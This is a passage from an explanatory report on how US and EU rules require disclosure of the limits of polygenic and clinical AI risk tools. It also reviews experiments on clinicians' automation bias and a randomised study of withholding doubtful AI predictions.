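Doctors see many risk predictions inside electronic health records, which come under a different federal agency. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) revised its requirements for decision support. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available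 to its users. They fall into nine groups:

- what the tool produces, who developed it and who paid for it (4 facts)
- its intended use, patients, users and role in the decision (4)
- cautioned out-of-scope use (2)
- its training data and inputs (4)
- steps to make its output fair (2)
- how anyone tested it on outside data (4)
- its measured accuracy and fairness, and any studies of its effect on patients (5)
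- how the developer monitors it after release (4)
- how often the developer updates it and corrects faults (2)

The third group is the closest federal law has come to requiring "do not use for" lines on all such tools. The developer must describe the tasks, situations or populations for which it cautions users against using the tool, and list known risks, unsuitable settings and other limitations. For the diabetes score in XPRS, the developer could caution against using it for people from populations in which nobody has tested it, and list as a limitation that a low score does not rule out diabetes.

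However, the rule sets no minimum standard of accuracy. If nobody has tested a tool on outside data, the developer can state that this information is not available. A careful reader would learn a lot from that statement, but the software could still display the prediction.

The duty also leaves out many polygenic results. It applies to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. If an outside laboratory sends a polygenic report as a PDF, the record system's developer does not have to supply the 31 facts about it.

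### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a rule that would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), was released on 28 October 2026 and removes only 14 criteria and revises seven others. It still abolishes the 31-fact disclosures, often called "model cards". According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, and the HTI-1 duties still apply until then.

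Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the repeal, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely. This estimate covers every change in the rule, including many unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health record software, welcomed several of ONC's changes, but its first statement did not mention the cards.

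The argument for leaving safety to the other two sets of rules is weak. Much of the decision support in health records falls outside FDA device review. Exempt software is supposed to let doctors review the basis for its advice, but no agency routinely checks this before the software goes on sale. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses factors such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That will be harder if developers no longer have to disclose what their tools use.

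### Whether anyone reads the label

ONC's claim about unread model cards is plausible, since a doctor with 15 minutes for each patient is unlikely to study 31 facts about a risk score. But nobody seems to have published a study of how often clinicians open the cards, or whether those who do make better decisions. The New York log study lends the claim some support, because it found that clinicians made little use of genetic results filed as PDFs. However, doctors might treat a description of the software differently from a patient's results.

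A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards are mainly for readers such as hospital committees, not doctors at the bedside. A committee can read a card once, before the hospital buys a tool, and reject the tool on behalf of hundreds of doctors who will never see the card. If the hospital buys the tool, it can later compare the developer's figures with its own results. On this view, how often clinicians open the cards is a poor measure of the disclosure's value.

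This is a good reply, but it does not cover every kind of mistake. A committee decides whether the tool suits the hospital's patients in general. It might reasonably approve a heart disease score that works well for most of them, but a doctor would still need a warning when a patient belongs to a group in which nobody has validated the score. If doctors do not open the cards, that is as much a reason to shorten and move them as to abolish them. ONC could have required developers to put the one or two most important limits beside the result.

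Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals should now demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, and ask for them again whenever a developer updates its model. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small practice has much less bargaining power and may have nobody who can interpret the answers.

Disclosure also cannot replace monitoring. The essay cites a Medicare pilot, unrelated to genetics, in which AI helps decide whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them, so the staff approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A label written before the pilot could not have included these results, which became public because someone kept records and a lawsuit revealed them.

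### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device or part of one, if the device must pass an outside body's assessment before sale. Genetic tests generally need such an assessment under the EU's regulation on diagnostic devices.

Article 13 requires the developer to provide instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For a polygenic tool, this should mean separate results for each ancestry group, or a statement that none exist.

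Article 14 deals with human oversight and mentions automation bias by name. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely

The second item is unusual in law, but a developer could try to meet it with a paragraph about automation bias in a training manual. The article does not require evidence that clinicians then make fewer mistakes, and a doctor who knows about the bias may still be unable to tell which polygenic results to doubt. The duty to let doctors override the output is easier to verify. Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with suitable training.

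None of these duties applies to medical systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but in the summer of 2026 the EU delayed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports is now in force. AI in products that already have their own safety legislation now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, and HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* lists medical devices among these products. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first.

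The Act may not cover the simplest polygenic scores even then. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 exclude simple prediction systems based on basic statistics, and a developer could argue that a polygenic score is one of these because it is a weighted sum. The argument would be much weaker for software that uses machine learning to combine a score with medical records. A doctor could therefore receive more information about the limits of a sophisticated tool than about those of a plain score, although either may be badly calibrated for the patient. The EU's regulation on diagnostic devices would partly fill this gap, because it already requires instructions that cover a test's purpose, performance and limitations.

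### The College's advice as "do not use for" lines

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has given doctors much more specific advice about polygenic scores than any of these laws contain. Abu-El-Haija, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The clinical application of polygenic risk scores*, wrote it on the College's behalf as eight "points to consider". Rewritten as limits on use, they would read roughly as follows:

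> *Do not use a polygenic risk score to:*
>
> - diagnose a disease
> - rule out a disease, or a significant risk of it, because the score is low
> - predict risk with confidence in a patient whose population differs from the one studied
> - investigate a known or suspected single-gene disease without also testing for it directly
> - test a patient before discussing how the result will guide care
> - change a patient's care without evidence that the change helps
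> - depart from professional societies' guidelines on follow-up, where these exist
> - select embryos

The line on single-gene disease addresses an omission error, in which a doctor sees an average breast cancer score and overlooks a family history that points to a BRCA1 mutation. The advice here is unusually practical because the College names a better test.

The advice on changing care leaves some room for judgement. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues think it may be sensible to apply advice written for other kinds of risk when the action is harmless, such as checking fasting glucose after a high diabetes score. They are much more doubtful about preventive surgery based on a high cancer score. eMERGE similarly borrowed from existing guidelines.

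The College goes further in its summary, opposing clinical use of polygenic testing unless both doctor and patient clearly understand the test's limitations and how it applies to that patient. Many of the veterans who misread percentiles in the ProGRESS researchers' interviews would not have met this condition. But following the statement is voluntary, and the College describes it as an educational resource. The statement dates from January 2023, and the College advises readers to take account of later evidence.

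Professional advice has limited force in embryo screening. Companies were already selling polygenic scores for IVF embryos when the College published its statement, and two more, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, entered the American market in 2025. The College cannot fine them or withdraw their products, and they advertise directly to prospective parents, who may never hear of its position. Clinics also remain free to offer the test. The statement can still influence doctors, however. A fertility specialist who refuses to order the test can cite the statement to a disappointed couple, and a court might consider it if parents later sued a clinic.

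### One tool under each set of rules

The table shows what each set of rules would require of a company that wanted to sell XPRS, with its Korean diabetes score, to hospitals in the United States and Europe.

| Rules | When they would apply | What they would ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | If the software reads patients' DNA files | Intended use, limitations and performance, possibly with FDA review before sale | In force |
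| US laboratory rules | If a laboratory ran the test and sold only the results | Information that affects interpretation, on request | In force |
| HTI-1 | If the software came as part of a certified record system | 31 facts, including unsuitable uses and populations | Repealed from 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | If the software counts as a high-risk AI system | Accuracy, foreseeable misuse and results for particular groups, with a design that supports human oversight | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
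| The College's statement | Whenever a doctor considers the test | The eight limits listed above | Voluntary |

The company could satisfy any of the disclosure requirements by stating that researchers had tested the score in Korean adults and that its accuracy in other populations was uncertain. None of these requirements would automatically require it to block the result for a patient from another population. The FDA could make such a block a condition of sale, but it did not require one even for AvertD's age limit.

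## Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice

Warnings and the freedom to override a tool protect patients only if clinicians notice when the tool is wrong. This is hard to measure in ordinary practice, because nobody knows at the time which results are wrong. Researchers therefore give clinicians cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how often the clinicians follow it.

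The experiments below used mammograms, skin lesions, tissue slides and written cases. None used a polygenic score, so they are indirect evidence about polygenic tools.

### Choosing a baseline

The apparent size of automation bias depends a lot on whether wrong advice is compared with no advice or with correct advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no advice, and by 30 points compared with correct advice. Only the 15-point difference measures harm done by the tool, because the 30-point difference also includes the benefit that correct advice would have brought.

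Some researchers avoid this problem by having clinicians judge each case before and after seeing the advice. But committing to an answer first may make clinicians less likely to follow bad advice, so these studies could underestimate over-reliance in clinics where the tool's result appears first.

### Radiologists and a fictitious AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

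| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff with a reliable tool would have seen little difference between them. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those ratings wrong.

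The differences probably overstate the harm, because they are measured against performance with correct advice. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The study is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

A smaller study of omission errors did have an unaided baseline. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

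The effect may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. This makes it more plausible that the findings apply to a polygenic score, which is usually a simple weighted sum rather than an AI model.

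### Physicians using a language model that sometimes erred

A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them choose whether to consult ChatGPT on each. One group received error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases.

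The physicians given the wrong advice had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. As in the mammography study, the comparison group received good advice, so the difference in scores reflects both the harm from bad advice and the missed benefit of good advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model. The effect on those who read the wrong suggestions may therefore have been larger than the group average.

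### Dermatologists who mostly kept their own opinion

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency. In the study, 223 dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw AI advice and could then reconsider.

In 1,384 decisions, dermatologists were wrong at first and the advice was right. They switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 decisions, they were right at first and the advice was wrong. They kept their answer in 487 of these (86%), so wrong advice overturned 82 correct judgements. The net gain of 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions fits the overall improvement of about one percentage point that Küper and colleagues report.

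This small average gain includes a larger loss on the cases with wrong advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that dermatologists' accuracy on such cases fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. Its figures match those of Küper and colleagues so closely that it probably reanalyzes the same data. When non-experts classified works of art in a comparable task, accuracy fell further, from 51.2% to 34.0%.

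The dermatologists still erred mainly by relying too little on the AI, passing up 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. Training that only made them more suspicious of AI would probably have made this worse.

### Pathologists under time pressure

A polygenic tool gives a number rather than a diagnosis that is right or wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied another task that produces a number, asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. After a two-week break, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

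The AI improved accuracy overall, but it also led experts to abandon a correct first assessment for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier studies from other specialties. Some of these assessments might have changed after two weeks even without advice, because people rarely give the same estimate twice.

Time pressure made the errors resulting from these reversals larger, though it did not make the reversals more frequent. This partly supports the FDA's concern about urgent decisions.

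Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen. The AI's figure influenced experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first assessments did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less. Anchoring helped on average because the AI was mostly accurate, but a badly calibrated tool could influence experts just as strongly.

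### When clinicians accept advice they distrust

Asking clinicians whether they trust a tool is much easier than planting errors in its advice. The pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) did both. Its 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases, each with a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it.

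Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected about a sixth of the correct ones (112 of 680). A questionnaire alone would have suggested that these clinicians could tell good advice from bad, without showing how often they accepted the bad advice.

The researchers did not ask participants for their own diagnosis, so the study can't show how many of them would have been right without the AI. They also did not independently check participants' professional credentials. Most participants were nurses, so the 50% figure should not be taken as an estimate for doctors.

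### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose explanations to reduce over-reliance, expecting that a doctor who can see the reasoning will spot a mistake. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition: the diagnosis with a confidence level, a heat map of the relevant parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

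The clearest results come from 623 lay people who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI's diagnosis alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. The language model's written explanation had larger effects, a gain of 13.4 points and a loss of 21.1. The explanation therefore made the advice more persuasive without helping people judge whether to believe it. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the language model described the mole's shape as a sign of cancer.

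Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the condition in their own words, and found that wrong advice did almost no harm, whatever kind of explanation came with it. They attribute this to the physicians' expertise. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's web page about the study, Xu says that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a novice may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which supports this view.

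But without help, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. They saw about 380 wrong suggestions, so at that rate they would have diagnosed only about 44 of those cases correctly on their own. With so few correct diagnoses to overturn, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect.

The written explanations did not clearly help the physicians either. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 points with the plain diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which could help them decide when to seek a second opinion.

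These results give little reason to expect that XPRS's chart of gene contributions would reduce over-reliance. A dermatologist can compare an explanation with the lesion, but a GP has no way to check whether CDKAL1 should be at the top of the chart.

### Whether warnings and training help

AvertD's approval relies on compulsory training, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to help users stay aware of automation bias. The 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. That is discouraging, because 20 hours is far more than most doctors are likely to spend learning about one test. However, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. The course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

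The nurse-dominant pilot is also inconclusive about feedback. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and they gained ten points for a good decision or lost ten for a bad one. This feedback was quicker and clearer than any user of a polygenic score will ever get, but participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations over the whole session. The pilot had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether participants would have done worse without it.

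Evidence on written disclosure is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite one study in which model cards reduced automation bias and others in which such information had no effect. By their classification, none of these studies tested the tool's intended users, so the findings can't settle whether the American model cards were worth keeping.

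None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to see a warning or not, so they don't show whether a boxed warning helps. A general warning that AI can make mistakes seems less promising than a specific one, because it could make doctors doubt every result equally, which the dermatologists already did too much. If a warning said that researchers have not tested the score in people of the patient's ancestry, a doctor would at least know which result to doubt.

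### Whether it helps to decide first

Another remedy is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the advice. The strongest evidence for this comes from teacher training. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom problems before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without any. Both groups that saw advice received six good recommendations and six misleading ones.

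When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of answering correctly and were much less likely to copy the bad recommendation in full. They did slightly worse than the other group when the advice was good, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes a reduction of about 40% in the odds of a correct answer, so judging first may still make trainees meaningfully less accurate when the advice is good.

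Trials with physicians are less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after writing down their own answers. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, while physicians' initial answers without it averaged 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

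This trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. When advice is that good, doctors who stick to their first opinion will usually do worse than if they had followed the advice. The trial is therefore a fair test of how much deciding first harms performance when the tool is good, but it provides only weak evidence on whether deciding first protects doctors from bad advice.

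Xu and colleagues did include wrong advice, and randomly assigned physicians to decide either before or after seeing the AI's advice. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. When physicians saw the AI's written explanation first, the share classed as deferential to the AI was 19 percentage points higher, which is partly why Xu and colleagues recommend deciding first. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, about 19 in each, so the difference is about four people.

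The definition of "deferential" is also a problem because it covers physicians who got cases right only when the AI was right. Unaided accuracy was 11.5%, and each physician received two or three wrong suggestions, so about three-quarters of physicians would get none of those cases right even if they ignored the AI.

Everett and colleagues noticed an unexpected drawback of letting the doctor go first. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but it also received the physician's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's suggestions 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of another physician's suggestions for the same case only 3% of the time. A polygenic score doesn't have this problem because its calculation doesn't use the doctor's opinion, but a language model that explains the score to the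 doctor could.

Having clinicians decide first may also help patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a fictional consultation were averse to diagnostic AI unless the physician had made an independent assessment before looking at its output.

### Why the results differ so much

| Experiment | Result with wrong advice | Baseline |
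|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower | Cases with correct advice |
| 10 breast-screening readers | Sensitivity 32 points lower for missed cancers | Reading without AI |
| 223 dermatologists | Accuracy 7 points lower | Their own first judgement |
| 153 primary care physicians | Almost no loss of accuracy | Their own judgement without AI |
| 68 nurses and physicians | Accepted 50% of wrong recommendations | None |

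Part of the variation comes from the baselines, and part from the difficulty of the tasks. Wrong advice can do the most damage when clinicians would otherwise get a case right but are unsure of their answer. If nearly everyone fails unaided, as the primary care physicians did, there are few correct answers for wrong advice to change. If a case is very easy, hardly anyone will believe the wrong advice.

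How easily clinicians can check the advice probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that AI has worked well in mammography and colonoscopy trials because it points to a spot the doctor can inspect. Checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one independently. This explanation fits Lyell and Coiera's review, but Sánchez presents it as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

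Expertise usually reduces over-reliance. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI. GPs judging skin lesions did far worse in an older survey, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*. Only 10% of the 50 GPs correctly disagreed with a fictitious tool when it was wrong, though those who knew more dermatology did better. The GP results are more worrying for polygenic scores, because most doctors who receive these scores are not geneticists.

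The proportion of wrong advice affects participants' behavior and the apparent results. In the pilot with mostly nurse participants, more than half of the recommendations were wrong, which should have made participants suspicious. With a tool that is usually right, clinicians might be less alert to the occasional error.

Xu and colleagues' results for lay people show that whether a remedy helps can depend on how often the AI is wrong. Each person saw 12 AI diagnoses, two of which were wrong, and written explanations produced a larger overall gain than the plain diagnosis (7.7 points compared with 4.8). If people had responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would have lost this advantage once about 42% of its diagnoses were wrong. A polygenic tool could exceed that error rate for patients from one population while remaining accurate for most others, so a good average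 result would not show that its explanations were safe for everyone.

The experiments also differed in their incentives. The dermatologists were unpaid volunteers who answered a mass email, and they may have felt little need to reconsider their answers. Everett and colleagues paid physicians $100 or $199 for an hour. No participant in any of the experiments could harm a patient or face a lawsuit. Real consequences might make doctors check the advice more carefully, or might make them more reluctant to overrule a tool that their hospital has approved.

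### Planting an error in a polygenic score

Because a risk estimate is neither right nor wrong about one patient, an experimenter has to introduce the error in the tool or in how it is used. For example, the software might double every risk, or a score validated only in Europeans might be used for a patient whose family comes from Ghana.

The outcome also has to be something other than a correct diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues describe a suitable measure called weight of advice:

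weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a GP estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease at 5%, sees a polygenic tool's figure of 11%, and settles on 8%. The weight given to the tool's figure is (8 − 5) ÷ (11 − 5), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the GP ignored the tool, and 1 means the GP adopted its figure. The measure is unstable when the GP's first estimate and the tool's figure are close, and undefined when they are equal.

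Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which GPs gave AI estimates of cancer risk an average weight of about 0.54, compared with the roughly 0.3 that people typically give outside advice. These GPs were fairly receptive but not necessarily over-reliant, because a weight of around 0.5 is generally reasonable for sound advice that is independent of the first estimate. A more useful test would show the same GP one patient for whom the score is valid and another for whom it isn't. A GP who gives both results a weight of 0.5 is ignoring the score's limits.

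Researchers should also measure whether wrong advice changes the treatment decision. If a clinic offers statins at a ten-year risk of 10%, a change in estimated risk from 5% to 8% makes no difference, but a change from 8% to 11% leads to a prescription. The wording of the advice could also affect the decision. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites evidence that telling clinicians what to do biases their decisions more than giving them descriptive information, so "ten-year risk 11%" should be safer than "start a statin", even if both come from the same faulty score.

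GPs could easily decide first, because they can estimate risk from age, blood pressure and cholesterol before opening the genetic result. But this may protect them less than it protected the trainee teachers, who could check misleading advice against the facts of the classroom problem. A GP can't tell from a patient's low clinical risk whether a high polygenic score is wrong.

A realistic experiment would concentrate the errors in one group of patients. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a similar design with people who had just learned to classify images of tissue by the proportion of dark and light cells. The fictitious AI was wrong about all ten samples with one particular proportion and right about the other 50. A polygenic version could use a score that is sound for most patients but useless for those of one ancestry. Software that withholds doubtful predictions would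 need the same kind of test.

The case would also need to give the doctor a clue that the score is unreliable for this patient, such as the patient's ancestry alongside a statement of the populations in which researchers validated the score. In the mammography experiment, the image was the clue. If nothing in a polygenic case shows that the score is unreliable, a doctor who follows it has not made an error of judgement, and the experiment measures only how much doctors trust risk tools in general.

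## Withholding doubtful predictions: a randomised study of 259 clinicians

Clinicians often follow wrong advice when they see it, so a developer might do better to hide doubtful predictions. A guardrail called selective prediction does this by using a rule to choose which predictions to hide and displaying a message that the decision is left to the clinician.

Estimates of how well withholding doubtful predictions works usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without the tool. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption at the University of Michigan with cases of hospital patients who had trouble breathing. Hiding wrong predictions undid part of the damage they caused. But when predictions were hidden, clinicians missed more needed treatments than they did with no AI. The study did not involve genetics,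 so it is indirect evidence about polygenic tools.

### How a filter decides what to hide

The basic rule compares a confidence score with a threshold:

show the prediction if confidence ≥ threshold; otherwise defer to the clinician

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong prediction does ten times as much harm as leaving the clinician without one, the tool should show only predictions with less than a 10% chance of being wrong. This is a version of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970.

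Raising the threshold usually reduces errors but also leaves more patients without a prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions of coverage, the fraction of predictions the tool shows, and risk, the average error among those. In the Michigan study, the AI made 135 predictions, about 25% of them wrong. Hiding 28 of them reduced coverage to 79% and the error rate among the rest to 9%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls errors that remain "silent" failures because the user gets no sign that anything is wrong.

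A confidence threshold doesn't suit a polygenic tool very well. When software diagnoses pneumonia, a probability near 50% means the diagnosis is uncertain. But a ten-year risk of 50% from a polygenic tool may be well calibrated, and a risk of 2% may be badly wrong for a patient unlike those in the source studies. It would make more sense to withhold predictions for patients who are genetically distant from the validation population.

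Genetic distance predicts accuracy better for some polygenic scores than for others. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* divided people into 20 bands by genetic distance from the source sample and measured the accuracy of scores for taking up smoking in each band. For a score derived from Europeans, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96, meaning that accuracy fell consistently as distance increased. For a score derived from people of African ancestry, the correlation was only −0.33, so a filter based on distance would have hidden many results that were at least as accurate as those it showed.

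### The patients, the clinicians and the hidden predictions

The Michigan researchers used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient's lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. Common causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have none, one or more of these. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

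Each clinician saw nine cases, with the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each of the three conditions from 0 to 100, then chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. About three-quarters of the 259 participants were physicians, and nearly all the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

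All 259 clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all three of the AI's scores for each patient, while 134 saw a filtered set. Where the filter hid a score, the screen showed "the model defers to you". Before starting, the filtered group had to pass a knowledge check by selecting the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

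The researchers simulated the filter, using the correct diagnoses to choose 28 predictions to withhold. Nearly all were wrong, but the researchers deliberately included a few correct ones (about 11%) because a real filter would sometimes hide a good prediction. Three of each clinician's six AI cases included at least one of the 28.

### Fewer false alarms, but no fewer missed treatments

The table covers only decisions about those 28 predictions. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinicians and between patients.

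| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Seeing the predictions, which were mostly wrong, cut correct treatment decisions by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered five of those points. Diagnosis recovered almost completely, from 53% to 62%. (Another version of the paper gives diagnostic accuracy as 66%, 56% and 64%, which is the same pattern.)

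Hiding the AI's doubtful predictions reduced unnecessary treatment but not missed treatment. When a patient did not need a treatment, the prediction had usually been a false alarm, and hiding it brought unnecessary treatment back down from 55% to 41%. When a patient did need a treatment, the prediction had usually been that the disease was unlikely. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when a message meant to be neutral replaced the wrong prediction, 41% when they saw the prediction, and 31% when they had no AI.

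This is the study's most important finding for anyone designing a guardrail, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Of the six measures in the table, only missed treatments differed significantly between withheld predictions and no AI. The researchers chose the study's size to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy, which hardly changed. They also compared each AI group with the cases done without AI, but did not compare the two groups with each other.

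Another problem is that the cases without AI always came first, so haste or tiredness could have made clinicians miss more treatments in the later cases. Missed treatments rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, which fits this explanation. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown whether this happened.

The table also leaves out the benefit of the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate and seen by both groups. Clinicians made 76% of the corresponding treatment decisions correctly without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% with the filter. Weighting all 135 decisions equally gives roughly 73%, 75% and 77% overall. On this rough calculation, clinicians did best with the filtered tool, even though they did worse with it than with no tool on the predictions it withheld.

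Clinicians working alone did much worse on the 28 predictions (62%) than on the other 107 (76%). The AI tended to fail on cases that people also found difficult, so a filter that works as intended will leave clinicians with the harder decisions.

### Experience with AI, and length of training

About 30% of participants said they had already used AI in their practice, and this group seemed less affected by the withheld predictions. They missed 35% of needed treatments without AI and 37% when the tool withheld its prediction. Among the other participants, the figure rose from 30% to 43%.

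There is only weak evidence that experience teaches clinicians to read a deferral correctly. Only 37 experienced clinicians saw the filtered version, and the researchers did not test the difference between experienced and other participants because the groups were too small. Experienced participants were also older and more likely to be physicians. The survey question about experience referred to "a clinical decision support tool", which some may have taken to include simple alerts. The difference also mostly disappears in the diagnoses, where missed conditions rose from 40% to 45% among experienced users and from 39% to 47% among the rest.

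Longer training seemed to help against wrong predictions but not against withheld ones. Wrong predictions lowered correct treatment decisions by 18 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 10 among physicians. When the tool withheld a prediction, missed treatments rose by 10 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 11 among physicians. These comparisons are also untested.

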